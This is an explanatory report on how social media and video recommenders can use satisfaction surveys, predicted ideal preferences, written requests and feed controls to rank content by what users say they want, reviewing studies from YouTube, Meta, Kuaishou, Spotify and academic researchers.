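YouTube asks viewers in surveys to rate videos from one to five stars. In *On YouTube's Recommendation System* (2021), YouTube's Cristos Goodrow explained that only time spent on videos that viewers give four or five stars counts as "valued watchtime". YouTube's help page still lists these surveys among the recommender's main signals.

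The procedure is much the same on every platform. The platform asks the survey question about a small random sample of views. Random sampling matters because a small minority of users produces most likes and comments. The platform then trains a model to predict the answer from data about the person, the item and the history between them. The model can estimate an answer for each pairing of person and candidate item, including the great majority that the platform never asks about. YouTube keeps some answers out of the training data to check how accurate the estimates are. Finally, the platform adds the estimate to its value model as another term.

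Few people answer satisfaction surveys. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. The question "Are you satisfied with this video?" appears on about 0.5 percent of views, and users click on less than 2 percent of those prompts, which yields less than one answer per 10,000 views.

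If Kuaishou mixed these answers into its other training data, clicks and watch time would outweigh them. Li and colleagues therefore train a small, separate set of parameters on the answers. The main model uses the output of these parameters, but training it on behaviour doesn't change them, and training the part that predicts satisfaction doesn't change the main model. In a separate step, they train the main model to score videos that people called satisfying above those they called unsatisfying.

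The people who answer may also differ from those who don't. Meta corrects for this by giving more weight to answers from the kinds of people who seldom respond, based on facts such as age, region and past activity. It can't correct for differences the platform doesn't record. If Ines is on her fourth video after losing interest, she may well be less likely to answer a survey than she was during the first, so the survey would miss the part of the session she regrets.

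### What the prediction can and can't do

In the simplified value model, the gossip post scored 1.84 for Ines and the astronomy post 1.39. Suppose the platform now adds a term for the probability that she would call a post worth her time, and estimates it at 0.45 for the gossip post and 0.55 for the astronomy post. With a weight of 5 on the new term, the gossip post scores 4.09 and the astronomy post 4.14, so the astronomy post ranks first.

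The weight has to be that large because the two estimates are close together, as they typically are. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that the correlation between its predicted and actual answers was usually around 0.2, which means the predictions account for about 4 percent of the variation in answers. If half of all answers are "yes" and the predictions are well calibrated, about two-thirds of the estimates will be roughly between 0.4 and 0.6. If the platform knew for certain that Ines would say no to the gossip and yes to the astronomy, a weight of 0.5 would be enough to reverse the order.

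A weak prediction can still be useful when a system applies it to billions of views. In a 15-day test at Facebook in 2020, adding predicted "worth your time" answers to the ranking of political content cut views of misinformation by 12 percent. But for one person and one post, a predicted answer is a poor substitute for the person's own. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) reports that, on the film site MovieLens, people's own guesses about a film predicted their later ratings better than all the system's signals combined. Summaries of earlier guesses could not replace a new one. There too, users left most of the prompts asking for their answers blank.

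The wording of the question also affects the answer. Participants in the workshop had often found large differences between asking "Does this post make you angry?" and whether it would make people angry, or between asking whether someone likes a post and whether it is "good for the world". A platform can therefore try out questions until it finds an innocuous one whose answers justify demoting content it already wanted to demote. Former Facebook employees have said the company chose "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation.

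People mostly answer 4 or 5 on five-point scales. "Worth your time" is an easy standard to meet, so it does little to distinguish somewhat worthwhile posts from very worthwhile ones. The same problem could weaken valued watchtime. If viewers give four or five stars to 90 percent of what they watch, almost all of their watch time counts as valued, and the measure is close to ordinary watch time. YouTube has tried to spread the answers out with a scale that runs from "not good" through "good", "very good" and "extremely good" to "absolutely outstanding".

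### Do surveys bring people back?

A company is more likely to keep a survey term if it helps retention. In 2024 several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that at least one of their survey models was correlated with long-term retention, though others were not. The researchers knew of no clear public evidence of this at the time, but Meta and Kuaishou have since published some.

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey that asks viewers how well a video matches their interests. When Meta's older rules for identifying a person's interests marked a video as a match, the viewer agreed 48.3 percent of the time. A small model trained on the survey answers raised this precision to 63.2 percent. Its inputs are the main ranking model's existing predictions and some new features, so training on the survey partly improves how the system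 combines predictions of engagement.

Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, another team at Meta, compared three survey questions in *Retentive Relevance* (2026), using about 199,000 answers from 18 countries. They asked some people whether a video was worth their time, others how well it matched their interests, and others how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it. They then tested whether each answer helped a model predict if the person would come back the next day. They measured this with AUC, the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random person who returned than to a random person who didn't. The AUC was 0.830 without any survey answer, 0.828 with the "worth your time" answer and 0.838 with the interest answer, so neither answer improved the prediction significantly. Adding the answer about returning raised the AUC to 0.860.

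Bakhshi and colleagues used predicted answers to that last question to help rank a live video feed. If the estimated probability of a positive answer is above 0.76, the video gets a fixed boost. If it is below 0.38, the video gets a penalty that grows as the estimate falls. Estimates in between have no effect, so the predictions change the ranking only when they are fairly certain.

| Source | What the survey asks about | Live test | Feedback from users | Retention |
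|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Satisfaction with the video | 7 days, 5.1% of traffic | "Satisfied" answers up 0.5% to 0.9% | Seven-day measure up about 0.04% |
| Meta | Match with interests | Over 10 million users | High ratings up 5.4%, low ratings down 6.8% | Up, no figure in the announcement |
| Bakhshi and colleagues | Likelihood of returning for similar posts | 14 days | "Not interested" responses down 2.6 percentage points | Sessions per user up 0.030 ± 0.026 percentage points |

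The gains in retention are tiny where the companies give figures, and the last one could be close to zero. But none of the three tests showed that using surveys in ranking drove people away, and engagement rose in all of them. Platforms therefore have little commercial reason to avoid ranking by surveys, at least in the mild form that companies have tested.

The tests are also short, and Bakhshi and colleagues state that theirs can't establish any longer-term value to users. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building* (2025), from a research project that sends news recommendations to volunteer readers, found little or no published work on how people's experience of a recommender develops over time. Nobody seems to know how long a change takes to have its full effect, or how long the effect lasts.

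### What does "worth your time" measure?

The question that best predicted retention is also furthest from the campaign's original aim. If Ines is honest, she will answer that she is very likely to return for more celebrity gossip, since she does so most evenings. She is accurately predicting her own habit, but a feed that ranks by her answer could strengthen the habit she wants to lose.

There is a hint of this in Meta's data. For different types of content, Bakhshi and colleagues calculated how closely people's average answers to the survey questions agreed. The correlation between likelihood of returning and "worth your time" was 0.69 for videos about learning, motivation and do-it-yourself projects, but 0.51 for videos about celebrities, technology and fashion. Expecting to return is therefore a less reliable sign that people think videos are worth their time when the videos are about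 celebrities than when they are about learning.

"Worth your time" is better in this respect because it prompts people to compare the item with whatever else they could have done. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, this means judging whether the item's value, v, was greater than W, the value of the alternative. A question about satisfaction doesn't ask for that comparison. Li and colleagues base their satisfaction question on the theory of experienced utility, which holds that the way to find out how good an experience was is to ask the person having it. They want to capture the immediate quality of the current video, which they deliberately distinguish from long-term interests and values.

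All these surveys ask about one item at a time, but much of what people care about shows up only over many items. Ines might truthfully say that each of 20 gossip clips was worth its two minutes and still think that the 40 minutes were a waste. She might also give five stars to each of 50 cheerful introductions to the planets, even if watching them all left her no better at finding Jupiter than watching the first. A dull video on how to focus binoculars might get three stars, even if it was the one she needed.

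Goodrow came close to the problem when he described staying up late watching random videos instead of learning a new language on YouTube. A star rating will flag the random videos he didn't enjoy but not the ones he did, and it doesn't show whether he can now hold a conversation in the new language. Similarly, when Facebook tested its question about inspiration, Gupta hoped that a quotation about community might lead someone to volunteer more. The survey could show that the person felt inspired, but not whether they volunteered.

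A rating is therefore better evidence of satisfaction with an item than of progress towards something the person cares about. To measure progress, a platform would have to know what Ines is trying to do and ask her about it later, perhaps by checking after a month whether she has found Jupiter. Narrow user-level questions of this kind have shown measurable effects, but this one would be much harder to use in ranking, because a month contains thousands of recommendations and the platform couldn't tell from one answer which of them helped. As a compromise, participants in the workshop suggested asking about whole sessions, which would at least detect the 40 minutes of gossip.

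## Ranking by what people ideally want

People give star ratings and answer "worth your time" surveys about things they have already seen. A platform could instead learn what people would ideally want to see and recommend that. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023) tested this with news articles. People were less likely to choose the articles that matched their ideals and enjoyed them less, but felt better off for having read them.

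### Predicting two preferences for each reader

In a training study, 898 people looked at 52 social media posts of news articles. They rated how much they *actually* wanted to read each article and how much they would *ideally* want to, both on 100-point scales. They also rated how likely they were to read it now and to save it for later.

Khambatta and colleagues used these ratings to train random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. For each of ten articles, one forest predicted a person's actual preference and another predicted their ideal preference. The only inputs were the person's "read now" and "save for later" ratings of the other 42 posts, so the system could estimate a new person's ideal preferences without asking about them.

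The predictions were off by about 25 points on average. Still, the article a model ranked first was among the person's own top three at least 55 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for a random pick from ten articles.

In the main experiment, 6,488 new people rated the 42 posts and then got one recommendation from the ten remaining articles. Each person was randomly assigned to get the article the system predicted they would actually want most, the one it predicted they would ideally want most, or a randomly picked article. Both kinds of personalised recommendation did better than the random picks on every measure.

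The main comparison covers the 2,504 people in the first two groups for whom the models disagreed, because the others would have received the same article from both models. The ideal model was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, while the actual model was more likely to recommend a story about a salacious paternity scandal.

| Measure (1–7 scale unless stated) | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
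|---|---|---|
| Chose the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Liked reading it | 4.12 | 3.77 |
| Found the recommendation helpful | 3.83 | 4.32 |
| Expected it to make them better off | 3.37 | 4.06 |
| Felt better off after reading | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Thought the company had their interests at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
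| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

Khambatta and colleagues preregistered 11 predictions, and the ten results in the table all came out as predicted. They also expected the actual-preference group to be keener to read similar articles in future, but it wasn't.

### From one article to a real feed

Everyone in the experiment had to read the recommended article, including the 60 percent of the ideal-preference group who had turned it down in favour of a random one. This makes the two groups easier to compare, since otherwise only willing readers would have given ratings. But on a real feed, most of the people who turned the article down would have scrolled past it.

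As a rough calculation, suppose people who turn down an article do something else that they would rate 3 out of 7 for making them better off. The average is then 0.40 × 3.91 + 0.60 × 3 = 3.36 for the ideal-preference group and 0.52 × 3.20 + 0.48 × 3 = 3.10 for the other group, so the advantage falls from 0.71 points to 0.26. If they would rate the alternative only 1, the advantage falls to 0.02. The calculation assumes that willing and unwilling readers benefit equally, which fits the data, since the effect on feeling better off did not differ significantly between them.

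The evidence for a commercial benefit is weaker than the evidence for a benefit to users. The differences in willingness to pay and in intention to return are small, with p-values of 0.012 and 0.028. Neither would pass a strict correction for testing 11 outcomes, which requires a p-value below about 0.005, though most of the other results easily would. The study also measured only what people said they would do, and didn't check whether they would have come back or paid.

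The actual-preference model was also a weak competitor. When the two models disagreed in the training data, its pick scored only 4 points higher than the ideal model's pick on how much people actually wanted to read it. The ideal model's pick scored 15 points higher on how much they ideally wanted to read it. A platform with years of click data could probably find articles much more tempting than the one about the paternity scandal. Khambatta and colleagues expect better data to make the effects larger, which is plausible, but the loss of clicks could grow too.

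The benefits are all self-reported, and people gave their ratings immediately after reading one article. Some may have guessed which answers the researchers hoped for. The design gave them few clues, because each person saw only one recommendation and the main study never asked about ideals, but the article itself was a clue. Few people would report that reading about a paternity scandal had made them better off, whatever they thought of the study. Also, someone who feels better off after one article about pensions may not feel that way after reading forty.

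### Choices made for later

People also express something like an ideal preference when they choose now what to watch later. *Highbrow Films Gather Dust* (Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman, 2009) uses four months of records from Quickflix, an Australian company that rented DVDs by post. Customers kept a queue of films they wanted, held up to three discs at a time and paid no late fees. They were therefore choosing what to watch later when they added a film to the queue, and what to watch right away when they picked from the discs they had.

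Milkman and colleagues distinguished "should" films, which mainly offer long-term benefits, from "want" films, which mainly offer immediate pleasure. They had 145 volunteers rate films on both scales and used a statistical model to extend the scores to the whole catalogue. The strongest "should" film was *Kokoda Frontline*, an Oscar-winning documentary from 1942. The science-fiction thriller *Alien vs. Predator* was near the other end.

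Across 101,545 rentals, customers kept a film only about 2 percent longer if it was one standard deviation closer to the "should" end. The model predicts that the same customer would keep *Kokoda Frontline* about a day and a half longer than *Alien vs. Predator*. The records show that customers returned highbrow films later, but they don't support the suggestion in the paper's title that the films went unwatched.

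Customers also changed their minds about which film to watch first. When the film higher in the queue was more of a "should" film than the next one, they returned the two in reverse order 13.3 percent of the time, compared with 11.3 percent when it was less of a "should" film.

When Milkman and colleagues asked 121 people why they had put off a documentary and watched another film first, 65 percent said the other film was more appealing when the time came, while 31 percent said they were saving the documentary for the right mood. The gap in holding times also shrank as customers gained experience, which wouldn't be expected if waiting were the best plan. The films they rented remained about as highbrow as before, so the gap didn't shrink because they gave up on highbrow films.

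Subscribing to a podcast is also a choice about what to listen to later. *Choice of Implicit Signal Matters* (2022) describes a live test of two podcast recommenders at Spotify, one trained on subscriptions and the other on plays. People's subsequent listening differed substantially between the two. Training on plays can favour certain types of show and undermine what the researchers call users' aspirational interests. If Ines subscribes to an astronomy podcast but mostly plays one about celebrities, a model trained on plays will learn mainly from the celebrity podcast.

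The researchers' remedy was calibration, which keeps the mix of categories in a list close to the mix of the person's interests. If a fifth of Ines's interests are scientific, about two of her ten recommendations should be too, even if ten celebrity podcasts would get more plays. The platform still has to decide how to measure her interests. Astronomy will get a smaller share if the platform uses her plays than if it uses her subscriptions.

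Neither signal requires asking users anything. Subscribing is still a form of engagement, but it involves more of a decision than letting the next episode play. It is an imperfect sign of what people ideally want, because they also subscribe to shows they already love and forget to cancel subscriptions they no longer care about.

Yang, Sobolev and colleagues (2019), in *How Intention Informed Recommendations Modulate Choices*, asked 105 students in New York directly about their aspirations and followed them for four weeks. The students chose up to eight podcast topics they wanted to listen to, then subscribed to up to ten shows from a ranked list. The list put the most popular shows first for half the students and shows that matched their chosen topics first for the others. The students then all used a podcast app as they liked.

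Students who got the matching list spent a 24.9 percent higher share of their listening time on their chosen topics over the four weeks, although the list appeared only once, at the start. The groups did not differ significantly in total listening time, so a company that tracked only hours would have concluded that the list made no difference.

The app's home page showed some students only their subscriptions. For others, it added episodes from five shows chosen by an ordinary recommender that learned from those subscriptions. The extra shows raised satisfaction among students who had started with the matching list and lowered it among those who had started with the popular one. An ordinary recommender may therefore work better when it learns from choices that people made with their aims in mind.

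This is better evidence than a rating given after one article, because the students had four weeks to drift back to whatever was easiest. But the shows they chose at the start filled their home pages, so inertia may explain some of the effect. Yang and colleagues also paid a $20 bonus to students who used the app at least five days a week, and people who aren't paid to listen may stop.

### Re-ranking Twitter by stated preference

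News and podcasts mostly affect the person who chooses them, but a political feed also affects how people see each other. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, audited Twitter (now X) in February 2023. For each of 806 users, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the engagement-based ranking would have shown, and the researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. They then showed each user both sets in random order and asked about every tweet, including whether the user wanted to see tweets like it. This question measures a stated preference rather than an ideal one.

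The tweets selected by the engagement-based ranking were angrier than the latest tweets by 0.47 standard deviations, and more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents by 0.24 each. Overall, people wanted the selected tweets very slightly more, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they wanted the political ones less, by 0.18.

Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline for each person from the same 20 or so tweets. A tweet scored 1 if the person wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't. The ten highest-scoring tweets made up the timeline. It contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than the engagement-based one, and more happiness. It was also less partisan, with less hostility between political groups.

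But most of the political improvement came from showing people fewer tweets from their political opponents. The new timeline had less hostility towards the user's own side, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Ranking by what people say they want could therefore make a feed more pleasant while confirming more of what they already believe.

The small pool of tweets, about half of which Twitter had selected for engagement, may partly explain this. People might have welcomed civil tweets from their opponents if there had been more of them. Milli and colleagues also tried breaking ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of those without hostility. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more of their own side. Designers can therefore rank by stated preferences and still pursue a separate social aim, at least where people are indifferent. However,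 the re-ranking was a simulation, and nobody used the new timelines.

More recent studies of the platform have looked at broader values instead of individual posts. According to Stanford's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026), researchers measured the values of 715 X users on a standard scale of 19 values, from humility to hedonism. They compared each user's "For You" feed with their feed of followed accounts. Posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to reach the "For You" feed than posts that matched them, because people often engage with what they disagree with.

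In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), 715 users chose which values they wanted their feeds to express, and a language model labelled the values in each post. The resulting order did not correlate with the engagement-based order, but this does not show that people would be better off with it. Ziv Epstein, who led the study, warns that ranking by people's own values could produce feeds that merely echo their tastes, much as Milli and colleagues found with politics.

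These studies support the claim that engagement does not capture something people care about. None of them repeats Khambatta and colleagues' comparison over weeks of ordinary use, which would be the most useful next test.

### Are ideals just respectable answers?

The main objection to ranking by stated ideals is that people may describe their ideals in a way that makes them look good, which psychologists call social desirability bias. Ines may say she wants astronomy because it sounds better than gossip. A feed based on her answer would then match other people's expectations of her, and it would bore her. This is partly why economists have traditionally trusted people's choices over their statements.

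Some of the evidence fits the objection. In the training study by Khambatta and colleagues, the article the model picked for each person scored 6.6 points higher on actual preference than the single most popular article. For ideal preference, personalising gained only 3.2 points. One explanation is that people's ideals are more alike than their temptations, as they would be if everyone were repeating the same idea of what a good reader reads. Similarly, Milkman and colleagues used strangers' ratings instead of asking Quickflix customers what they thought they should watch, and those ratings predicted how long customers kept the discs.

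But an ideal can be both common and sincere, like most people's wish to be healthy. The models may also have been worse at learning how people's ideals differ.

The Twitter audit provides some evidence against the objection that people answer to look good to researchers. Ranking by people's answers removed posts from their opponents but kept posts insulting those opponents. People trying to look good would more likely have said that they wanted to hear from both sides and disliked insults, whoever the target. This is only a partial reply, though, because the word "ideally" probably invites more respectable answers than Milli and colleagues' question did.

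In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) tried to reduce the bias by having people curate a news feed for a fictional person rather than for themselves. They interviewed 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who had said they wanted high-quality news but engaged with low-quality posts. The participants considered their feeds more satisfying than one designed to maximise engagement, and the feeds also contained higher-quality news. When choosing posts, the participants balanced accuracy and diversity against what would entertain the person.

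People have less reason to flatter a fictional character than themselves. But choosing for someone else may introduce social expectations about what one ought to show other people. Parents often choose more vegetables for their children than for themselves. The study is also small, and it deliberately left out people whose engagement matched what they said they wanted.

What people do about their ideals is stronger evidence than what they say about them. Quickflix customers gave up one of only three slots for each highbrow film they rented, and with experience they returned such films sooner rather than renting fewer of them. Someone who ordered documentaries only to feel cultured would have had good reason to stop. The students in the podcast trial listened to more of what they had said they wanted when the app made it easy to find. Both groups acted on their ideals, though not completely.

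In the Khambatta experiment, a person could rate the finance article, the science article and the foreign news 90 out of 100 without giving anything up. Ines could likewise rate every astronomy post highly, and a feed ranked strictly by those ratings would drop the gossip she shares with her sister. If the app instead asked her to divide an hour's viewing between astronomy and gossip, she would have to decide how much gossip to keep. Her answer would be closer to a reflective preference, and she could change it after living with the result, as users of *Compass* (2026), a system for steering video feeds, can.

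## Letting people tell the feed what they want

A platform can let Ines write a request, such as "more astronomy I can do with binoculars, less celebrity gossip", instead of estimating her ideals from her ratings. Facebook and Threads already accept requests like this. The platform then has to turn the request into scores for an enormous number of posts, and decide what to do if she keeps opening the gossip.

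### From a sentence to a score

A language model can read a request and judge whether an item fits it, but on a platform with a billion items, judging every one for each request would be far too slow. The platform could have the model judge only the 500 or so posts that candidate generation selects, but if Ines has rarely opened anything about astronomy, there may be hardly any astronomy among them.

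Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, get around this by doing nearly all of the language model's work in advance. They used one language model to generate requests that users of the film site MovieLens might make, from asking what to watch tonight to aspirational requests about personal growth. Another model scored how well randomly chosen films matched each request, which produced 220,000 training examples.

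They then trained two faster models to reproduce those scores, a technique called distillation. One model converts a request into a list of numbers, and the other converts an item into a list of the same length. The system scores the match by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The platform can prepare the item lists ahead of time, so when Ines types a request, it runs a model only once and does simple arithmetic for the rest. This takes so little computation that the platform can use it during candidate generation as well as ranking.

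Real lists are much longer, but two numbers are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose Ines's request becomes (0.9, 0.1), the post about Jupiter's moons (0.8, 0.2) and the post about the actor's divorce (0.1, 0.9). The match is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 for the astronomy post and 0.18 for the gossip post. The platform adds this to its value model as one more term:

New score = existing score + w × match

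The existing scores were 1.39 for astronomy and 1.84 for gossip. If w is 1, they become 2.13 and 2.02, and the astronomy post ranks first.

Carroll and colleagues got better results by ranking all the films twice, once by how well they matched the request and once by predicted engagement, and combining the two ranks. In their user study the request had a weight of 0.995, which presumably left 0.005 for engagement. Because the catalogue has about 87,000 films, even that small weight strongly affects the order of the few hundred best matches. A film that ranks 5th for the request and 60,000th for engagement gets a combined rank of about 305, while one that ranks 100th and 2,000th gets about 110 and is recommended first.

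The study had 19 participants, all users of the film-rating site Letterboxd. Each spent eight minutes looking for films using genre and decade filters, and eight minutes using the same filters plus written requests. On seven-point scales, they rated the version with requests higher for how easily they could express what they wanted (6.2 against 3.2), for control (5.4 against 4.4) and for satisfaction (5.7 against 4.9). They had already seen 5 percent of the films recommended by the version with requests, against 15 percent with filters alone.

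The 19 participants marked 16 percent of the films as interesting when they could write requests and 14 percent when they couldn't, not a significant difference. Carroll and colleagues conclude that requests did not reduce engagement, but 19 people are too few to rule out a modest drop. The participants were also film enthusiasts looking for something to watch, which is close to searching. Ines's request has to keep working over weeks of evenings when she is tired, which an eight-minute session can't test.

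The method also learns from a language model's predictions of what people would like, since no real person made the requests in the training data. Because it scores each item separately, it can't yet handle requests about the feed as a whole. Ines could ask for less gossip, but not for a feed that is four-fifths astronomy and one-fifth gossip.

### Prompts inside YouTube Shorts

A platform would have to install CTRL-Rec, whereas *Compass* is a browser extension that changes the YouTube Shorts feed without YouTube's help. The user names a topic and chooses "See More" or "Avoid", and a language model expands the topic into a rubric, a short list of the kinds of video that fit the topic.

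YouTube loads upcoming videos a little early, so the extension has time to check them. A model describes each video from its title, other metadata and three thumbnails, and the extension measures how similar the description is to the rubric. If the similarity is borderline, a prompt in the feed asks the user whether the video is the sort of thing she meant, and her answer changes the rubric. If Ines watches several gossip clips and then dislikes one, another prompt suggests adding gossip to her "Avoid" list.

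The extension removes videos that match an "Avoid" topic before Ines sees them. If fewer than 6 percent of her videos over the past 48 hours match a "See More" topic, it searches for suitable videos, then plays and likes them in a background tab. In effect, it fakes the behaviour Ines would show if she already acted on her stated preferences, and YouTube's recommender treats this as interest. If the feed is slow to change, the extension inserts a matching video directly.

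The researchers tested the extension for 10 days with 15 people, who did up to five half-hour sessions each. Eight used the full version. The other seven used a manual version, in which they could write the same kinds of preferences but had to open a separate page to refine them or to press a button that realigned the feed.

| Average per person | Full version | Manual version |
|---|---|---|
| Share of feed matching "See More" topics | 49.3% | 20.3% |
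| Share of watch time spent on those videos | 58.7% | 21.0% |
| Refinements to preferences | 11.50 | 0.14 |
| Rounds of simulated viewing | 21.5 | 5.9 |

The figure of 0.14 refinements means that one of the seven people made one refinement. A contrast this large is convincing even in a small study, but the size of the effect on the feed is much less certain. Because the shares varied a lot from person to person, a rough calculation gives a range of about 10 to 48 percentage points for the true difference.

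With a sample of only 15, failing to find a difference is also weak evidence that none exists. The full version did no better at reducing unwanted videos. Its users gave higher ratings for time well spent, but the difference was not statistically significant. The feeds were about equally diverse in both groups, but a moderate loss of diversity could have gone unnoticed.

The full version had both the prompts and the automatic corrections, and the other had neither. *Compass* attributes the better feeds largely to the automatic corrections. Measuring how much the reflection itself contributed would require a third group with corrections but no prompts. Participants reflected mostly on topics, such as New York restaurants or the Champions League, and seldom on pacing or compulsive use, so someone could do all of this and still watch for an hour longer than she meant to.

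The participants came from a university population, earned $80 each and used the extension on a computer, although most people watch short videos on their phones. They also agreed not to use their study account for any other YouTube viewing. That made it easier to measure the extension's effect, but in ordinary life Ines's gossip evenings would keep shifting her recommendations back toward gossip.

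### Controls on Threads, Instagram and Facebook

Following an account used to be the main way people told a feed what they wanted. It counts for less now that the main feed on every major app mostly shows accounts "you never decided to follow", according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Your Algorithm*.

Facebook introduced "Show more" and "Show less" buttons in 2022 and has since renamed them "Interested" and "Not interested", according to Meta's *New Ways to Customize Your Facebook Feed* (2022). Search Engine Land's *Facebook offers new ways to customize your feed* reported at the time that pressing "Show more" raised a post's ranking score only temporarily. Facebook also has to guess much of what a press means. If Ines presses "Not interested" on a video about an actor's telescope, she may be tired of the actor, the telescope or the person who posted it.

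Written requests can remove some of that ambiguity. In February 2026, Meta launched Dear Algo on Threads (Meta, 2026). A user writes a public post that starts with "Dear Algo" and describes what she wants more or less of, and Threads adjusts her feed for three days. Other people can repost the request to apply it to their own feeds, so Ines could repost one from an experienced stargazer. But because the post is public, the feature is a poor fit for somebody who wants to cut down on dieting or alcohol content privately.

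Posts shown because of a request carry a label explaining why. In Technology Magazine's *How Meta's Dear Algo Makes 'Your Algorithm Work For You'*, Connor Hayes, the head of Threads, said that engaging with many of these posts should lead the main algorithm to keep showing similar ones after the request ends. PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days* reports that Meta did not disclose how it weighs requests against other signals.

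Instagram's Your Algorithm shows people a list of the interests its AI has inferred and lets them add or remove topics. Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (December 2025) announced it for Reels, the short-video feed, and it has since spread to other parts of the app. A reporter who tried it for Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026* added "snowboarding" and was surprised at how quickly the videos changed, though Instagram had mislabelled a skiing clip as snowboarding. The feature offered no way to ask for fewer ads.

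Facebook got its own version in October 2026. Sunil (2026), in *Meta launches ‘Your Algorithm’ on Facebook, giving users more control over recommendations*, reports that people can describe what they want in their own words and that recommendations adapt within the same session. According to Hutchinson (2026), in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*, Facebook may also ask a follow-up question when someone presses "Interested" or "Not interested", so Ines could explain that it's the actor she is tired of.

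When someone adds a new interest, Facebook gives it extra weight for a limited period (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls*). This works well for a person who only needs an introduction to a subject, because the feed will keep showing her the posts once she starts opening them. It works less well for Ines, who may need months of exposure before astronomy can compete with gossip.

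Meta also has a commercial reason to offer these controls. Ammon News' *Social media's next evolution* points out that platforms can use them to raise engagement, since people tend to consume what they have asked for. A request for more gossip therefore serves Meta's interest as well as one for more astronomy, and neither request specifies how long Ines wants to spend on Facebook.

### Why few people use controls

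People rarely use the controls that platforms already offer, and the controls often do little when people do use them, according to research that Carroll and colleagues cite. Some platforms let people build their own feeds, but *Compass* notes that only a small fraction of their users ever do.

Participants in the manual group of the Compass study had agreed to test a feed control and had just learned how to use it, yet they pressed the realignment button fewer than twice each on average. One forgot the system existed, describing it as "out of sight, out of mind". Another couldn't tell whether their preferences were too vague. People open a short-video app to relax, and when something feels wrong they find it easier to swipe than to work out why. They also have little reason to press a button again if pressing it has no visible effect.

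A control does little for users overall if few of them use it. Suppose 3 percent of users write a request, and it raises the share of wanted posts in their feeds from 20 to 50 percent. Across all users, the share rises by less than one percentage point. A change to the default ranking that raised everyone's share by two points would do more good overall, even though each person would barely notice it.

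Designers can get more from the same small effort by users if the system keeps acting on their preferences without further input. The two groups in the Compass study created similar numbers of preferences, but the full version of the extension kept acting on them by default, while people using the manual version had to remember to come back. The podcast trial by Yang and colleagues likewise asked students for their interests only once.

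A platform can also make it easier to start. Correcting a list of inferred interests is easier than writing one from nothing, and answering a question in the feed is easier than looking for a settings page. Most people in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues used the phone-limit tool once they had it. They had joined a study, so the share would probably be lower among the general public, but the result suggests that low uptake does not simply mean people are content with what they have.

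### When behaviour contradicts the instruction

Suppose Ines asks for less gossip and more astronomy, and the platform adds the request to her value model with a weight of 1. The astronomy post now outscores the gossip post, 2.13 to 2.02. She then has a bad week and watches a lot of gossip, so the system raises its estimate of how long she will look at the gossip post from 36 seconds to 39. At four points a minute, those three seconds raise the post's score by 0.20 to 2.22, which puts it back on top. Ines never withdrew her request, and the platform doesn't show her that it has stopped working.

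Trattner (2026), who studies news recommenders, discusses this conflict in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* His example is a person who spends two weeks reading about a serious illness because a friend is being tested for it. The friend turns out to be fine, but the feed may keep showing stories about the illness. Trattner argues that what people deliberately ask for today should count for more than what they did last month. Meta says it combines Facebook users' instructions with its existing signals, so users don't know when an instruction might lose its effect.

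A person can give conflicting signals about a single post. Facebook's engineers built a model from "Show more" and "Show less" responses, and Meta reported that people sometimes liked a post and then asked to see less like it. The request to see less is much less ambiguous, since a like may be a courtesy to a friend.

Platforms could resolve such conflicts in several ways. In the table, Ines has asked for no gossip and then opens a gossip clip her sister sent her.

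| Rule | Example | What happens to the gossip | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weigh the request against behaviour | Your Algorithm on Facebook | It may gradually return | She can't tell when the request has stopped working |
| End the request after a fixed time | Dear Algo | It may return after three days | Three days is too short to change a habit |
| Keep the request in force until a date she chose | Trattner's proposal | It stays out until then | The request may outlast her reasons for it |
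| Keep checking the feed and correcting it | Compass | The extension goes on removing it | Mistakes in matching repeat themselves |

Weighing the request against behaviour can help when people change their minds without updating their settings. Someone who asked for no politics during an election may have forgotten the request by the time she wants to follow a new government, and her behaviour can reveal the change. But in the two-selves model, this weighing also lets system 1 cancel an instruction that system 2 gave to restrain it, and the people with the strongest habits would lose their instructions soonest.

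Trattner would therefore let a "show less" request keep adapting to behaviour, but an explicit pause or removal should last for its stated period unless the user changes it. A month-long pause should not end because Ines reads one related article. He also wants platforms to let people suspend one interest without losing the rest, and to explain what will replace it, since Ines gains little if she removes gossip and gets quarrels about football instead.

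This rule seems the best of the four for removals, because a platform can carry out "none until March" exactly, apart from labelling errors. "More astronomy" is harder to promise because it doesn't specify an amount. A minimum share, like the 6 percent in Compass, would at least give the request a definite meaning that Ines could check.

If her behaviour keeps contradicting the request, the platform could ask her about it, but the timing would matter a great deal. Halfway through a clip about the divorce, she may well answer using system 1. She has a better chance of considering what she wants if the question appears when the pause is about to end, or the next time she opens the app.

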